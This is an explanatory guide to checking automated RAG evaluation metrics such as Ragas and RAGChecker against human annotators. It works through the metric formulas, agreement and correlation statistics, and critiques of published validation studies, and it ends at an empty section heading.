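# How to check automated RAG metrics against human annotators

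## What RAG metrics compute and how they are compared with people

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document collection as well as what it learned in training. Meta AI introduced the method in 2020, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) reviews 128 heavily cited studies of it published up to May 2025. A RAG system has two parts, a retriever and a generator. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. When a question arrives, the retriever embeds it in the same way and picks the nearest passages, perhaps the top five. The generator, a language model, receives the question and those passages (the context) and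 writes an answer. The retriever may return irrelevant passages, and the generator may add claims that the passages do not contain.

Having people read every answer is slow, so developers usually score RAG output with metrics computed by a second language model, called the judge model. These scores are inexpensive and look exact, but the judge model can make mistakes. To find out whether the scores agree with human judgement, someone has to label a sample of the outputs and compare the labels with the scores.

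The metrics that most often face this test come from Ragas, or follow its design. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed three metrics that need no reference answer (a model answer written in advance), because developers often have none. The open-source library of the same name has since added others and changed some of the originals. Four of its metrics matter here, the same four that Dong, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Graph Based RAG System Evaluation Framework*, put before human annotators. Each compares a different pair of texts:

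| Metric | Texts compared |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | answer and retrieved context |
| Factual correctness | answer and reference answer |
| Context relevancy | retrieved context and question |
| Response relevancy | answer and question |

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved context supports. In the 2023 version the judge model first received the question and the answer, with an instruction to create one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. A second prompt gave it the context and the list of statements, and required a short explanation and a yes or no for each. The score is then a simple ratio:

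faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

The Ragas library's documentation page, *Faithfulness*, keeps the same steps and ratio. In its example, the context describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. An answer that places his birth in Germany on 20 March 1879 breaks into two statements, one supported and one not, and scores 0.5. Users can now run the checking step with a small classifier from the company Vectara instead of a general language model, so two teams that both report "Ragas faithfulness" may have used quite different judges.

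Faithfulness measures whether the retrieved passages support an answer, regardless of whether it is true. An answer that repeats an error from a passage is faithful, while a true answer that goes beyond the passages is not. A reply such as "I don't know" contains no statements to check, so the ratio's denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

### Factual correctness

Factual correctness does need a reference answer, and the 2023 paper has no such metric. An early relative in version 0.1 of Ragas mixed two ingredients, by default weighting factual overlap at 0.75 and similarity of meaning at 0.25. The later metric drops the similarity part. According to Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, the judge model breaks both the answer and the reference into claims, then checks each set against the other text. Three counts come out of this:

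- true positives (TP): claims in the answer that the reference also contains
- false positives (FP): claims in the answer that the reference does not contain
- false negatives (FN): claims in the reference that the answer does not contain

From these follow precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

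F1 is the default score, but a user can ask for precision or recall alone, which can change the result a great deal. In the library's example, the answer gives only the location of the Eiffel Tower, while the reference gives its location and a height, so precision is 1.0 but F1 is 0.67.

TP counts claims in the answer and FN counts claims in the reference, so their sum may not equal the number of reference claims. For example, if the reference has five claims and three claims in the answer restate parts of two of them, TP is 3 and FN is 3. The formula then gives a recall of 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.50, although the answer covers only two of the five reference claims.

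The user also chooses how finely to split an answer into claims. The "atomicity" setting controls whether a sentence becomes one long claim or several small ones, and the "coverage" setting controls how much of the sentence's detail the claims keep. Both settings can change the score of the same answer. Suppose an answer makes four small claims, one of which is wrong. Its precision is 0.75 if the claims are scored separately, but 0.50 if they are combined into two, because the compound claim containing the error counts as wrong.

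### Context relevancy

Context relevancy concerns how much of the retrieved text bears on the question, and here the library has departed furthest from the paper. Es and colleagues had the judge model copy out the sentences of the context that could help answer the question, and divided:

context relevancy (2023) = extracted sentences / all sentences in the context

As late as May 2024 a documentation page, Ragas' *Context Relevancy*, still based the score on relevant sentences. The newer page, Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, describes something else. Two differently worded prompts each ask the judge model to rate the context as a whole: 0 for not relevant, 1 for partially relevant, 2 for completely relevant. The library halves each rating and averages the two:

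context relevancy (current) = (rating 1 / 2 + rating 2 / 2) / 2

When both ratings are valid, the score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The developers say they made the change to lower cost and reduce errors in splitting text into sentences. But the old formula lowered the score for every superfluous sentence, while the new one uses a judge model's overall impression. A long context with two useful sentences out of twenty scores 0.1 on the old formula, but a judge model that finds the full answer in it may well rate it 2. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, and validating one version provides little evidence about the other. Ragas' upgrade guide, *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4*, still describes the metric as the percentage of retrieved context that is relevant, which fits only the old formula.

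Context precision has a similar name but measures whether the useful passages come first. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds four Ragas metrics as a package for the statistical language R, describes the calculation. For each rank that holds a useful passage, the metric computes the share of passages down to that rank that are useful, then averages those shares. With useful passages at ranks 1 and 3, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. Adding ten useless passages below rank 3 would not change the score, so context precision cannot replace context relevancy.

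### Response relevancy

Response relevancy (also called answer relevance) is how directly the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true. The method is roundabout. From the answer, the judge model writes several questions that the answer could be answering. An embedding model converts these and the original question into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

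response relevancy = (1/N) × Σ cos(generated question i, original question)

The reasoning is that a reader can reconstruct the question from a direct and complete answer. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* gives the example of a question about France's location and capital. If an answer gives only the location, the questions generated from it are only about location, so they are less similar to the original.

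This formula is unchanged since 2023, and the current default is three generated questions. The documentation for version 0.2 listed the retrieved context among the inputs, while the later page uses only the question and the answer. The 2023 formula has no rule for evasive answers, but a reimplementation documented in NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* sets the score to 0 if the judge model marks all its generations as noncommittal. Rehman and colleagues report the same score for "I don't know".

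Cosine similarity scores are hard to compare with human judgments. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and even a good answer rarely scores 1. In the library's example, a direct answer to the question of when the first Super Bowl took place scores 0.917, whereas an annotator would simply call it relevant.

### One answer scored by hand

In an invented example, a visitor asks a town's RAG system, "When can I use the swimming pool, and what does it cost?" The retriever returns six sentences. Three give the weekday opening time, weekday closing time and adult price, and the other three describe the building's history. The reference answer makes five claims: the pool opens at 7 a.m. on weekdays, it closes at 9 p.m. on weekdays, adults pay 6 euros, children pay 3 euros, and the pool is closed on Sundays. The system's answer contains four statements.

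| Statement in the answer | Does the context support it? | Is it in the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| The pool opens at 7 a.m. on weekdays | yes | yes |
| It closes at 9 p.m. on weekdays | yes | yes |
| Adults pay 6 euros | yes | yes |
| Children swim free | no | no |

Faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75. For factual correctness, there are 3 true positives, 1 false positive (free entry for children) and 2 false negatives (the children's price and the Sunday closure). Precision is 3/4 = 0.75, recall is 3/5 = 0.60, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67.

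Faithfulness and precision are equal here by coincidence. If the reference had included the claim that children swim free, precision would rise to 1.0, but faithfulness would stay at 0.75 because the claim would still be missing from the retrieved sentences.

The 2023 formula gives a context relevancy of 3/6 = 0.50. The current formula would give the same six sentences (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 if the judge model's two ratings were 2 and 1. If the three generated questions had similarities of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81 to the visitor's question, response relevancy would be their mean, 0.87, even though the answer would misinform parents.

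### The parts of a validation study

A validation study begins with an annotated subset, the part of a system's outputs that people will label. Dong and colleagues, for example, drew a random tenth of their entries. Results from a random draw can be generalised to the whole collection, but the draw may contain few of the failures that the metric is meant to catch. The choice of questions can also narrow the sample. Rehman and colleagues used only questions that their source documents could answer, to test the metrics' judgements and not their treatment of refusals.

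The assessment unit is the item that receives one label. It may be a statement, a passage, a whole answer or a pair of answers, and it should match what the metric judges. Rehman and colleagues started with 90 questions, which produced 450 retrieved passages, 383 statements from generated answers and 90 whole answers to label. The annotators judged exactly the statements that the judge model had extracted, so the two sets of labels can be compared directly. However, this doesn't test the extraction, which is the first step in computing faithfulness. If the judge model dropped a claim while breaking up an answer, no annotator would see it. Statements from one answer also tend to share their faults, so 383 statements provide less information than 383 independent answers would.

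The rubric, a written set of labelling rules, has to settle difficult cases before annotation begins, such as paraphrases and partly supported compound statements. The ragR protocol allowed paraphrase, counted a direct inference from the text as support for a reference statement, and scored a compound reference statement 0 if an important part was unsupported. Annotators had to judge support from the supplied text alone, ignoring what they knew of the subject. They scored answer relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, using a description of each level.

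Then at least two annotators label the same units, working independently and without seeing the metric's scores. If they confer first, their agreement reflects the conversation rather than their separate judgments. Seeing a plausible score next to an answer can lead an annotator to accept it without enough scrutiny. Rehman and colleagues imposed both conditions and also barred AI tools and web searches, which could have let a language model influence the human labels.

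The analyst first measures how well the annotators agree with each other. If two careful people with the same rubric often disagree, either the rubric is vague or the question has no settled answer, and a metric that differs from one of them may not be wrong. The analyst has to measure this inter-annotator agreement on the original labels, before any discussion resolves the differences. It is also the baseline for the second comparison, between the annotators and the metric. For that, the analyst can compare the metric with each annotator and average the results, as Rehman and colleagues did for single items, or compare it with the annotators' mean score, as they did for whole questions. Deciding whether a metric that does well can replace an annotator requires a further test.

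One precaution in the design is to check a metric against labels that were not used to tune it. The Ragas library has a function that adds labelled examples to the judge model's prompt and by default holds back a fifth of the data for the check, as the source code in Ragas' *Metrics* shows. Another precaution is to record the whole configuration: library version, judge model, prompts, embedding model and settings. Es and colleagues ran their prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, an OpenAI model long since overtaken by later ones. Their results apply to that judge as it was in 2023, not to a better or worse one.

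### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of units that two raters label the same way. Suppose two annotators, Anna and Ben, each label the same 100 statements as supported or unsupported.

| | Ben: supported | Ben: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: supported | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Anna: unsupported | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 15 = 85 statements, so raw agreement is 0.85. This measure is easy to understand, but it somewhat overstates how consistently they judge the statements. Anna labels 80% of them "supported" and Ben 75%, and two people assigning labels at those rates without reading anything would often agree.

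Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is defined as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance from each rater's own label frequencies. Chance would have Anna and Ben both choose "supported" with probability 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 and both choose "unsupported" with probability 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so p_e is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. In other words, the pair achieved 57% of the agreement that chance left open to them. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less. The same calculation works with the metric in Ben's place.

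For ordered labels such as 0, 0.5 and 1, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on these three levels, two annotators who choose neighbouring labels get half credit, and two who choose opposite ends get none. When nearly all units receive the same label, kappa can fall well below raw agreement, whereas Gwet's AC1 stays close to it.

Cohen's kappa takes two raters who have both labelled everything. Real studies often have five annotators who each did part of the work. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, missing labels and several kinds of scale, because it starts from disagreement:

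α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the average difference between labels that different raters gave to the same unit. D_e is the disagreement expected between pairs drawn at random from all the labels. The analyst chooses how to measure difference. For unordered categories, it is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they do not. For numerical scores, it is the squared distance between them, so 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as 1 against 2. A unit with only one label is excluded because there is no second label to compare it with.

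In the example, D_o is 15/100 = 0.15. The pool holds 200 labels, 155 "supported" and 45 "unsupported", so two labels drawn at random from it differ with probability 2 × 155 × 45 / (200 × 199) = 0.35. Alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.35 = 0.57, almost the same as kappa. Alpha and kappa differ more when raters use the labels at very different rates, because alpha estimates chance from everyone's pooled labels, while kappa estimates it from each rater's own label rates.

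Whether a kappa or alpha between a metric and annotators is good enough depends on how well the annotators agree with each other. A kappa of 0.57 is respectable if the annotators reach 0.60 with each other, and poor if they reach 0.90.

### Correlation, and why it is not agreement

Metrics that return a score on a continuous scale rarely match a human rating exactly, so many studies report a correlation instead. Three are common. Pearson's r measures how closely the paired scores fall on a straight line:

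r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is the human score for an output, y is the metric's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Spearman's ρ replaces every score with its rank and then applies the same formula, so that only the order counts and tied scores share an average rank. Kendall's τ goes through all possible pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if the human and the metric put the same output on top, and discordant if they do not:

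τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A variant called τ-b adjusts for ties, which are common when people rate on a short scale. All three coefficients run from −1 to 1.

Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ can differ on the same data. Suppose annotators rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scores them 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. One of the six pairs is in the wrong order, and r is 0.83, ρ is 0.80 and τ is 0.67. Readers therefore need to know which coefficient a "correlation of 0.8" refers to. For metrics with fixed categories, the validation function in Ragas returns Cohen's kappa under the name "correlation". The level of comparison also belongs in the report, since a coefficient may compare scores for individual outputs (item-level) or average scores for whole systems (system-level).

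None of the three coefficients registers whether the scores are right. Consider five answers for which annotators and metric both give faithfulness scores.

| Answer | Annotators | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The points lie on a straight line and the metric ranks the answers in the same order as the annotators, so the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all equal 1. But the metric scores every answer 0.3 too high. A developer who releases answers that score at least 0.5 would release all five based on the metric's scores, but only D and E based on the annotators' scores.

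Rehman and colleagues detect this with three error measures. The signed mean difference is the average, over all questions, of the human score minus the metric's score. Here it is −0.3, which means the metric scores too high on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, so they add the mean absolute error (MAE), which ignores the sign and is also 0.3 here. The root mean squared error gives more weight to large errors, so it rises well above the MAE when a few questions have very large errors.

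A metric can also have small errors but rank answers poorly. If the annotators and the metric both score every answer between 0.90 and 0.95, no error can exceed 0.05, but the metric may order the answers no better than chance.

Which failure matters depends on how the score is used. Someone choosing between two versions of a system needs the metric to score the better one higher, so an offset that is the same for both does no harm. Setting a release threshold, or telling a client that the documents support 90% of statements, requires the score itself to be accurate, and correlation with human ratings alone is no evidence of that.

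## Choosing the better of two answers in the first tests of RAGAS and RAGChecker

A validation study can avoid matching scores to ratings by asking people only for a choice. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the metric agrees if it gives that answer the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which this happens:

pairwise accuracy = pairs where the metric scores the annotators' choice higher / all pairs

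Choosing between the two answers at random would give an accuracy of about 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.70 is only about 0.20 better than chance. Correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The RAGAS paper validated its metrics this way in 2023. A year later, the paper on RAGChecker, a library from Amazon, also used pairs of answers, but took them from a different source and measured agreement by correlation.

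### Ragas on WikiEval

Es and colleagues knew of no public dataset with the human judgements they needed, so they built one and called it WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events from 2022 onwards, after the reported end of ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT wrote a question from the introduction of each page, then answered it with the introduction as context. Each question now had a good context and a good answer, and each of these needed a weaker partner:

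- For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered the question again without seeing the page.
- For answer relevance, a prompt told ChatGPT to answer "in an incomplete manner".
- For context relevance, the researchers padded the introduction with sentences from pages that link to it. For the few pages without such links, ChatGPT wrote the extra text.

Two annotators fluent in English picked the better item in each pair and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge model was gpt-3.5-turbo-16k. For comparison, the researchers had ChatGPT score each item from 0 to 10 and had it choose between the two items directly.

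| | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT scores each item | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT chooses directly | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Agreement between the annotators | about 0.95 | about 0.90 | about 0.95 |

On faithfulness, Ragas matched the annotators' final choices about as often as the annotators had matched each other. It fell furthest short of that level on context relevance, where ChatGPT often had trouble picking out the crucial sentences from a long context. Es and colleagues attribute the lower figure for answer relevance to the often subtle differences between the two answers. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.65 to 0.87 for answer relevance and 0.56 to 0.81 for context relevance, so the data do not establish which of the two metrics was better.

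An accuracy of 0.95 on 50 pairs would mean 47.5 correct choices, which could result from counting a tie as half a point or from averaging several runs. Faithfulness scores can easily tie, because two short answers can both score 1.0. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found little information on how the original figure was calculated and proposed reporting three figures: a worst case that counts ties as errors, a middle case that gives them half a point, and a best case that counts them as correct.

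The way ties are counted can change a metric's score considerably. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran several metrics on WikiEval with newer judges. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, TruLens, another evaluation library, scored 1.00 in the best case, where ties count as correct, and 0.72 in the worst case, where they count as wrong. It never ranked the weaker answer higher, but it gave both answers the same score in 28% of pairs. Ragas faithfulness with GPT-4o ranged only from 0.90 to 0.98.

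### RAGChecker on the output of real systems

In *RagChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compared answers from working RAG systems. Like the factual correctness metric in Ragas, their library computes precision, recall and F1 from claims, and it adds separate scores for the retriever and the generator. For the test, they combined two retrievers, one matching keywords and one comparing embeddings, with four generators: GPT-4, Mixtral-8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. This gave eight systems, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, they took one question from each of ten domains, from biomedicine to novels, which produced 280 pairs of answers.

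Seven in-house annotators and three graduate students compared the answers, with two people labelling each pair. They rated one answer against the other on correctness, completeness and overall quality, as significantly better, slightly better, tied, slightly worse or significantly worse. Ru and colleagues coded these ratings from −2 to 2. For each metric, they subtracted one answer's score from the other's, rescaled the difference to the same range, and correlated it with the human preference. This is a stricter test than pairwise accuracy because a larger preference should go with a larger difference in score.

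The table gives Pearson correlations for RAGChecker and a selection of its rivals. Llama3-70B was the judge for every metric that needed one.

| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Ragas answer similarity | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ragas answer correctness | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
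| TruLens answer relevance | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Ragas answer relevance | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| One annotator with the other | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L count the words and word sequences an answer shares with the reference. Answer similarity, the strongest of the metrics compared with RAGChecker, compares embeddings of the same two texts. Its Spearman's ρ for completeness was slightly higher than RAGChecker's, at 0.61 against 0.58.

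The two tests used different criteria, so the 0.08 for Ragas faithfulness cannot be compared directly with the earlier 0.95. Ru and colleagues' annotators judged whether answers were correct and complete, whereas faithfulness measures whether the retrieved passages support an answer. The eight systems also differed little in faithfulness, with averages between 88% and 96% by RAGChecker's own measure. The result is good evidence against using faithfulness as a substitute for correctness, but it provides very little evidence about how well Ragas detects unsupported statements.

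The human labels also have a weakness, because annotators were instructed to consult a critique by GPT-4, which was shown next to each answer and compared it with the reference. The two annotators of a pair could therefore agree because they relied on the same critique. The critiques may also have led them to favour answers that agree with the reference, and RAGChecker measures that agreement. GPT-4 was also the generator in two of the eight systems whose answers it critiqued.

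Ru and colleagues also report that the annotators agreed 90.95% of the time, but that figure includes cases where their labels were one step apart. Two people choosing at random among five labels would agree 52% of the time by that standard, so the correlations between annotators are the more useful baseline.

Newer judge models did not close the gap to the annotators. When Li and colleagues reran RAGChecker, its Pearson correlation with the annotators' correctness labels was 0.46 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 0.50 with either Qwen2.5 72B or GPT-4o. These judges are now dated too, and the figures do not apply to current models.

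### Were the WikiEval pairs too easy?

Counting the words each answer shares with the source Wikipedia page might be enough to tell apart the two answers in a WikiEval faithfulness pair. ChatGPT was given the page for one answer and could reuse its wording. It wrote the other without the page, about events that were probably not in its training data.

Word overlap alone is nearly enough to choose the better answer in these pairs. Ispas and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.96 for K-precision, the share of an answer's words that also occur in the context, which is slightly above the original Ragas result. Li and colleagues found 0.86 for BLEU and 0.90 for ROUGE-L. None of these measures can distinguish a passage that supports a statement from one that contradicts it in similar words, so a high score on these pairs is weak evidence that a judge model can.

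The context pairs are even easier to tell apart. The weaker context is always the original plus some extra text, so a rule that picked the shorter one would always find the original. The 2023 Ragas formula should have benefited too, because it divides the number of extracted sentences by the total number of sentences, and the extra text increases that total. It still reached only 0.70, which suggests that the judge model was erratic in choosing sentences.

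The word-overlap measures did much worse on the pairs from real systems. In Li and colleagues' rerun, BLEU's correlation with human preferences on correctness was 0.30, and ROUGE-L's was 0.40. These figures cannot be compared directly with the accuracies of 0.86 and 0.90, because both the statistic and the quality being judged differ. But the metrics that use judge models also stayed near or below 0.5, and the annotators' correlation with each other was only 0.64. These results are consistent with real outputs being harder to tell apart, though nobody has shown this by having people judge both kinds of pair on the same criterion.

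Research on hallucination, meaning content that a model invents, has met the same problem. *Mycelium* (2026) distinguishes natural errors, synthetic errors that researchers insert, and semi-natural errors that a model makes under conditions arranged to provoke them. WikiEval's answers without context are semi-natural. In machine translation, *HalOmi* (2023) compared error detectors on ordinary translations and on translations from a deliberately disturbed model, and concluded that findings from the disturbed model probably do not transfer to ordinary translations.

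How easy an artificial error is to spot depends on the detector. *Chainpoll* (2023) rejected the question-answering part of the HaluEval dataset because its invented wrong answers averaged 66 characters and its clean answers 14, so length alone would nearly separate them. Yet *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) treats HaluEval's errors as realistic, and the embedding-based detectors it tested there also flagged every faithful answer. A set of pairs is worth testing with a few crude rules, such as length and word overlap, before trusting it, because if a crude rule does as well as the metric, the pairs are not testing what the metric is meant to measure.

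*On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) nevertheless defends artificial examples, arguing that many applications have too few natural errors to test with and that developers routinely write synthetic test cases for other software. This is reasonable if the pairs serve as a minimum requirement. Although passing proves little, a metric that fails has a fault that can be found before anyone pays for harder annotation.

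Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, found such a fault. They repeated the WikiEval design with 100 Romanian pairs per metric, two native speakers as annotators and three Gemini models as judges, and added a control set in English. Using the 2023 formulas, they obtained these accuracies:

| Judge model | Faithfulness, Romanian / English | Answer relevance, Romanian / English | Context relevance, Romanian / English |
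|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% / 98% | 85% / 68% | 79% / 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% / 94% | 76% / 84% | 93% / 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% / 98% | 76% / 84% | 0% / 8% |

Creanga and Dinu attribute Gemini 3 Flash's failure to a lack of reasoning depth. But when they asked the model simply to choose the better Romanian context, it agreed with the annotators in 5% of pairs. A judge that could not tell the contexts apart would be right about half the time, unless ties count as errors, so this result suggests that the model consistently preferred the padded version. A developer can often trace such a consistent error to the prompt or the scoring code.

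### What a paired comparison leaves out

Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot make one look worse than the other. In a correlation across many questions, however, difficulty can raise or lower human and metric scores together. An annotator's general strictness also cancels out in a pair because it applies to both answers.

Comparing pairs also ignores the level of the scores, as a correlation does. If people would rate two answers 0.8 and 0.6 for faithfulness, a metric ranks them correctly whether it scores them 0.5 and 0.4 or 0.99 and 0.98. A correct choice therefore cannot show whether a metric's score of 0.8 means the same as a person's. Ispas and colleagues found that K-precision chose correctly in 96% of the pairs, but many unfaithful answers scored in the middle of the scale, where they overlapped with faithful ones. A developer often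 could not have told from a single answer's score whether the answer was faithful.

Testing the level of a metric's scores requires ratings of single answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) had two specialists in RAG evaluation score 50 answers for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and compared their scores with those of Ragas 0.4 using GPT-5.1 as judge. The specialists' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with each other, and of 0.83 and 0.77 with Ragas. With that judge, the average over many answers deserves more trust than any single score. The averages were close, at 0.75 and 0.70 for the specialists and 0.76 for Ragas, but Ragas was within 0.1 of the first specialist on only 54% of answers, while the specialists were within 0.1 of each other on 80%.

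The meaning of a score may also depend on the answer's length. Levy and colleagues used three prompts to generate answers to 50 questions from the same contexts. One-sentence answers averaged 0.82 for faithfulness, and detailed answers averaged 0.64. No person labelled these answers, so the drop may partly reflect unsupported detail that people would also have marked down. A long answer makes more claims that can fail, and a threshold chosen on short answers may be too strict for long ones.

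People still cite the WikiEval figures as general evidence for metrics of this kind. Cohen, Houri and colleagues (2026), in *RAGXplain*, cite all three to support the dimensions their own tool scores, although the tool uses its own prompts and Ragas has since replaced its context relevancy formula. They also had two annotators rate 100 records from 1 to 5. Kendall's τ between the judge and the annotators was 0.88 for the tool's version of faithfulness and 0.65 for answer relevancy. But each annotator rated a different 50 records, so the study has no inter-annotator agreement to compare these numbers with.

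## A random tenth and two NLP annotators in the Munich knowledge-graph study

One way to choose which of a system's answers people should rate is to sample them at random. In October 2025, Dong and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich drew a random 10% of their entries and asked two annotators with a background in natural language processing (NLP) to rate each one on the four qualities that the Ragas metrics measure.

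The entries came from two English question-answering datasets, the test part of UDA-QA, which draws on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, which pairs questions people typed into Bing with answers written by people. These general questions need little specialist knowledge, unlike those in a medical or legal collection. The study used a standard RAG system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, wrote the answers. The same model also served as the judge of those answers.

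### Two scores from one graph

The study's main purpose was to test two new scores against Ragas 0.3.3 and against people. Both scores use a knowledge graph, a network in which nodes stand for things and links for the relations between them. The program builds one graph from the two texts under comparison, such as an answer and its retrieved context:

1. GPT-4o-mini breaks each text into triples of subject, relation and object, for example (pool, opens at, 7 a.m.).
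2. Each part of a triple becomes a node. One link runs from subject to relation and another from relation to object, each with a cost of 0.1.
3. An embedding model compares the subjects and objects of one text with those of the other. If two names have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the program links them at a cost of 1 minus the similarity.

The first score, multi-hop semantic matching, is the share of subjects and objects in the first text from which a sufficiently cheap path leads to the second:

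multi-hop score = entities in text 1 with a path to text 2 costing at most 0.5 / all entities in text 1

If the answer mentions a "pool", the context mentions a "swimming pool", and their similarity is 0.85, the link between them has a weight of 0.15 and the pool counts as matched. A subject with no similar name in the context can still count as matched through its object, because two steps of 0.1 and a link of 0.3 add up to exactly 0.5.

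The second score, community-based semantic overlap, uses the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into communities of closely linked nodes. Dong and colleagues define this score in two inconsistent ways. Their formula calculates the share of the first text's entities that are in a community with an entity from the second text, while their pseudocode calculates the share of communities that contain entities from both. Suppose three of an answer's four entities are in one community with entities from the context, the fourth is alone in a second community, and a third community contains only context entities. The formula gives 3/4 = 0.75 and the pseudocode gives 1/3 = 0.33. Unnecessary context lowers the pseudocode's score but may not change the formula's.

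Neither score compares relations. If the pool is open on Sundays according to the answer but closed on Sundays according to the context, "pool" and "Sundays" both match exactly and the multi-hop score is 1. The researchers leave comparing whole triples to future work. Until then, the scores would agree closely with annotators only if the errors in the answers also changed the names in them.

### Correlations with Ragas and with the annotators

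Dong and colleagues plot their correlation coefficients and describe them in words:

| Dimension | Multi-hop score and Ragas | Community score and Ragas | Both scores and the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | strong | weaker | moderate to high |
| Response relevancy | strong | weaker | moderate to high |
| Faithfulness | little correlation | moderate | moderate to high |
| Context relevancy | low | low | comparatively weak |

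The faithfulness row is odd because the multi-hop score showed little correlation with Ragas but at least a moderate one with the annotators' ratings. Ragas, which used GPT-4o-mini as judge, may have disagreed with the annotators about faithfulness. The difference may also come from the samples, if the comparison with Ragas covered all entries and the comparison with the annotators covered only a tenth. The correlation between Ragas and the annotators on that tenth would help show which explanation is right, but the discussion of the results covers only the two graph scores.

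Dong and colleagues blame their own method for the context relevancy result. They say retrieved passages contain many entities unrelated to the question, so the graph splits into loosely connected pieces and the scores drop. That is plausible, but there are at least two other possible explanations. If the retriever nearly always found relevant passages, the ratings would hardly vary, leaving little to correlate. The annotators may also have disagreed about what counts as relevant.

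Disagreement between annotators limits how well any metric can correlate with their ratings. Suppose the two annotators' ratings correlate at only 0.40. If their errors are independent, the reliability of their average rating is 2 × 0.40 / (1 + 0.40) ≈ 0.57, and even a perfect measure of relevance should correlate with that average at only √0.57 ≈ 0.76. Compared with that limit, a graph score's correlation of 0.50 would be fairly good.

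A reader who wants to interpret "moderate to high" therefore needs several facts that the paper's text does not give:

- the number of annotated entries, in total and from each dataset
- the rating scale and the instructions for using it
- the agreement between the two annotators, and the rule for combining their ratings
- the type of coefficient (the researchers cite literature on both Pearson's and Spearman's)
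- a confidence interval for each correlation

Annotators may not agree closely. In the literature that Brown and colleagues reviewed, research teams usually used three to five annotators with written guidelines and often reported agreement below a kappa of 0.7.

### Swapping in right and wrong answers

Dong and colleagues also ran a check that needs no annotators. They replaced the system's answers with the datasets' reference answers, then with deliberately wrong ones, and looked at how the scores changed. They reasoned that a sound metric should score the reference answers high and the wrong ones low.

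The multi-hop score was close to 1 for reference answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The community score worked well on wrong answers but poorly on reference answers. Ragas scores generally moved in the right direction but did not separate the groups sharply. Dong and colleagues conclude that the multi-hop score is more sensitive than Ragas when an answer is clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant.

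The check is useful because the experimenter knows in advance which answers are right. But the score a swapped answer should get depends on the metric. Response relevancy doesn't measure truth, so if the wrong answers stayed on topic, Ragas correctly did not lower their relevancy scores towards 0. A reference answer should get a 1 for faithfulness only if the retrieved passages support it, and the retriever may not have found passages that do. Factual correctness compares an answer with the reference, so swapping in the reference compares a text with itself.

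The swap also covers only the two ends of the scale. Metrics and annotators disagree mostly on answers that are partly right, and a score that jumps between 0 and 1 may grade those answers less well than one that changes gradually.

### A tenth of how many?

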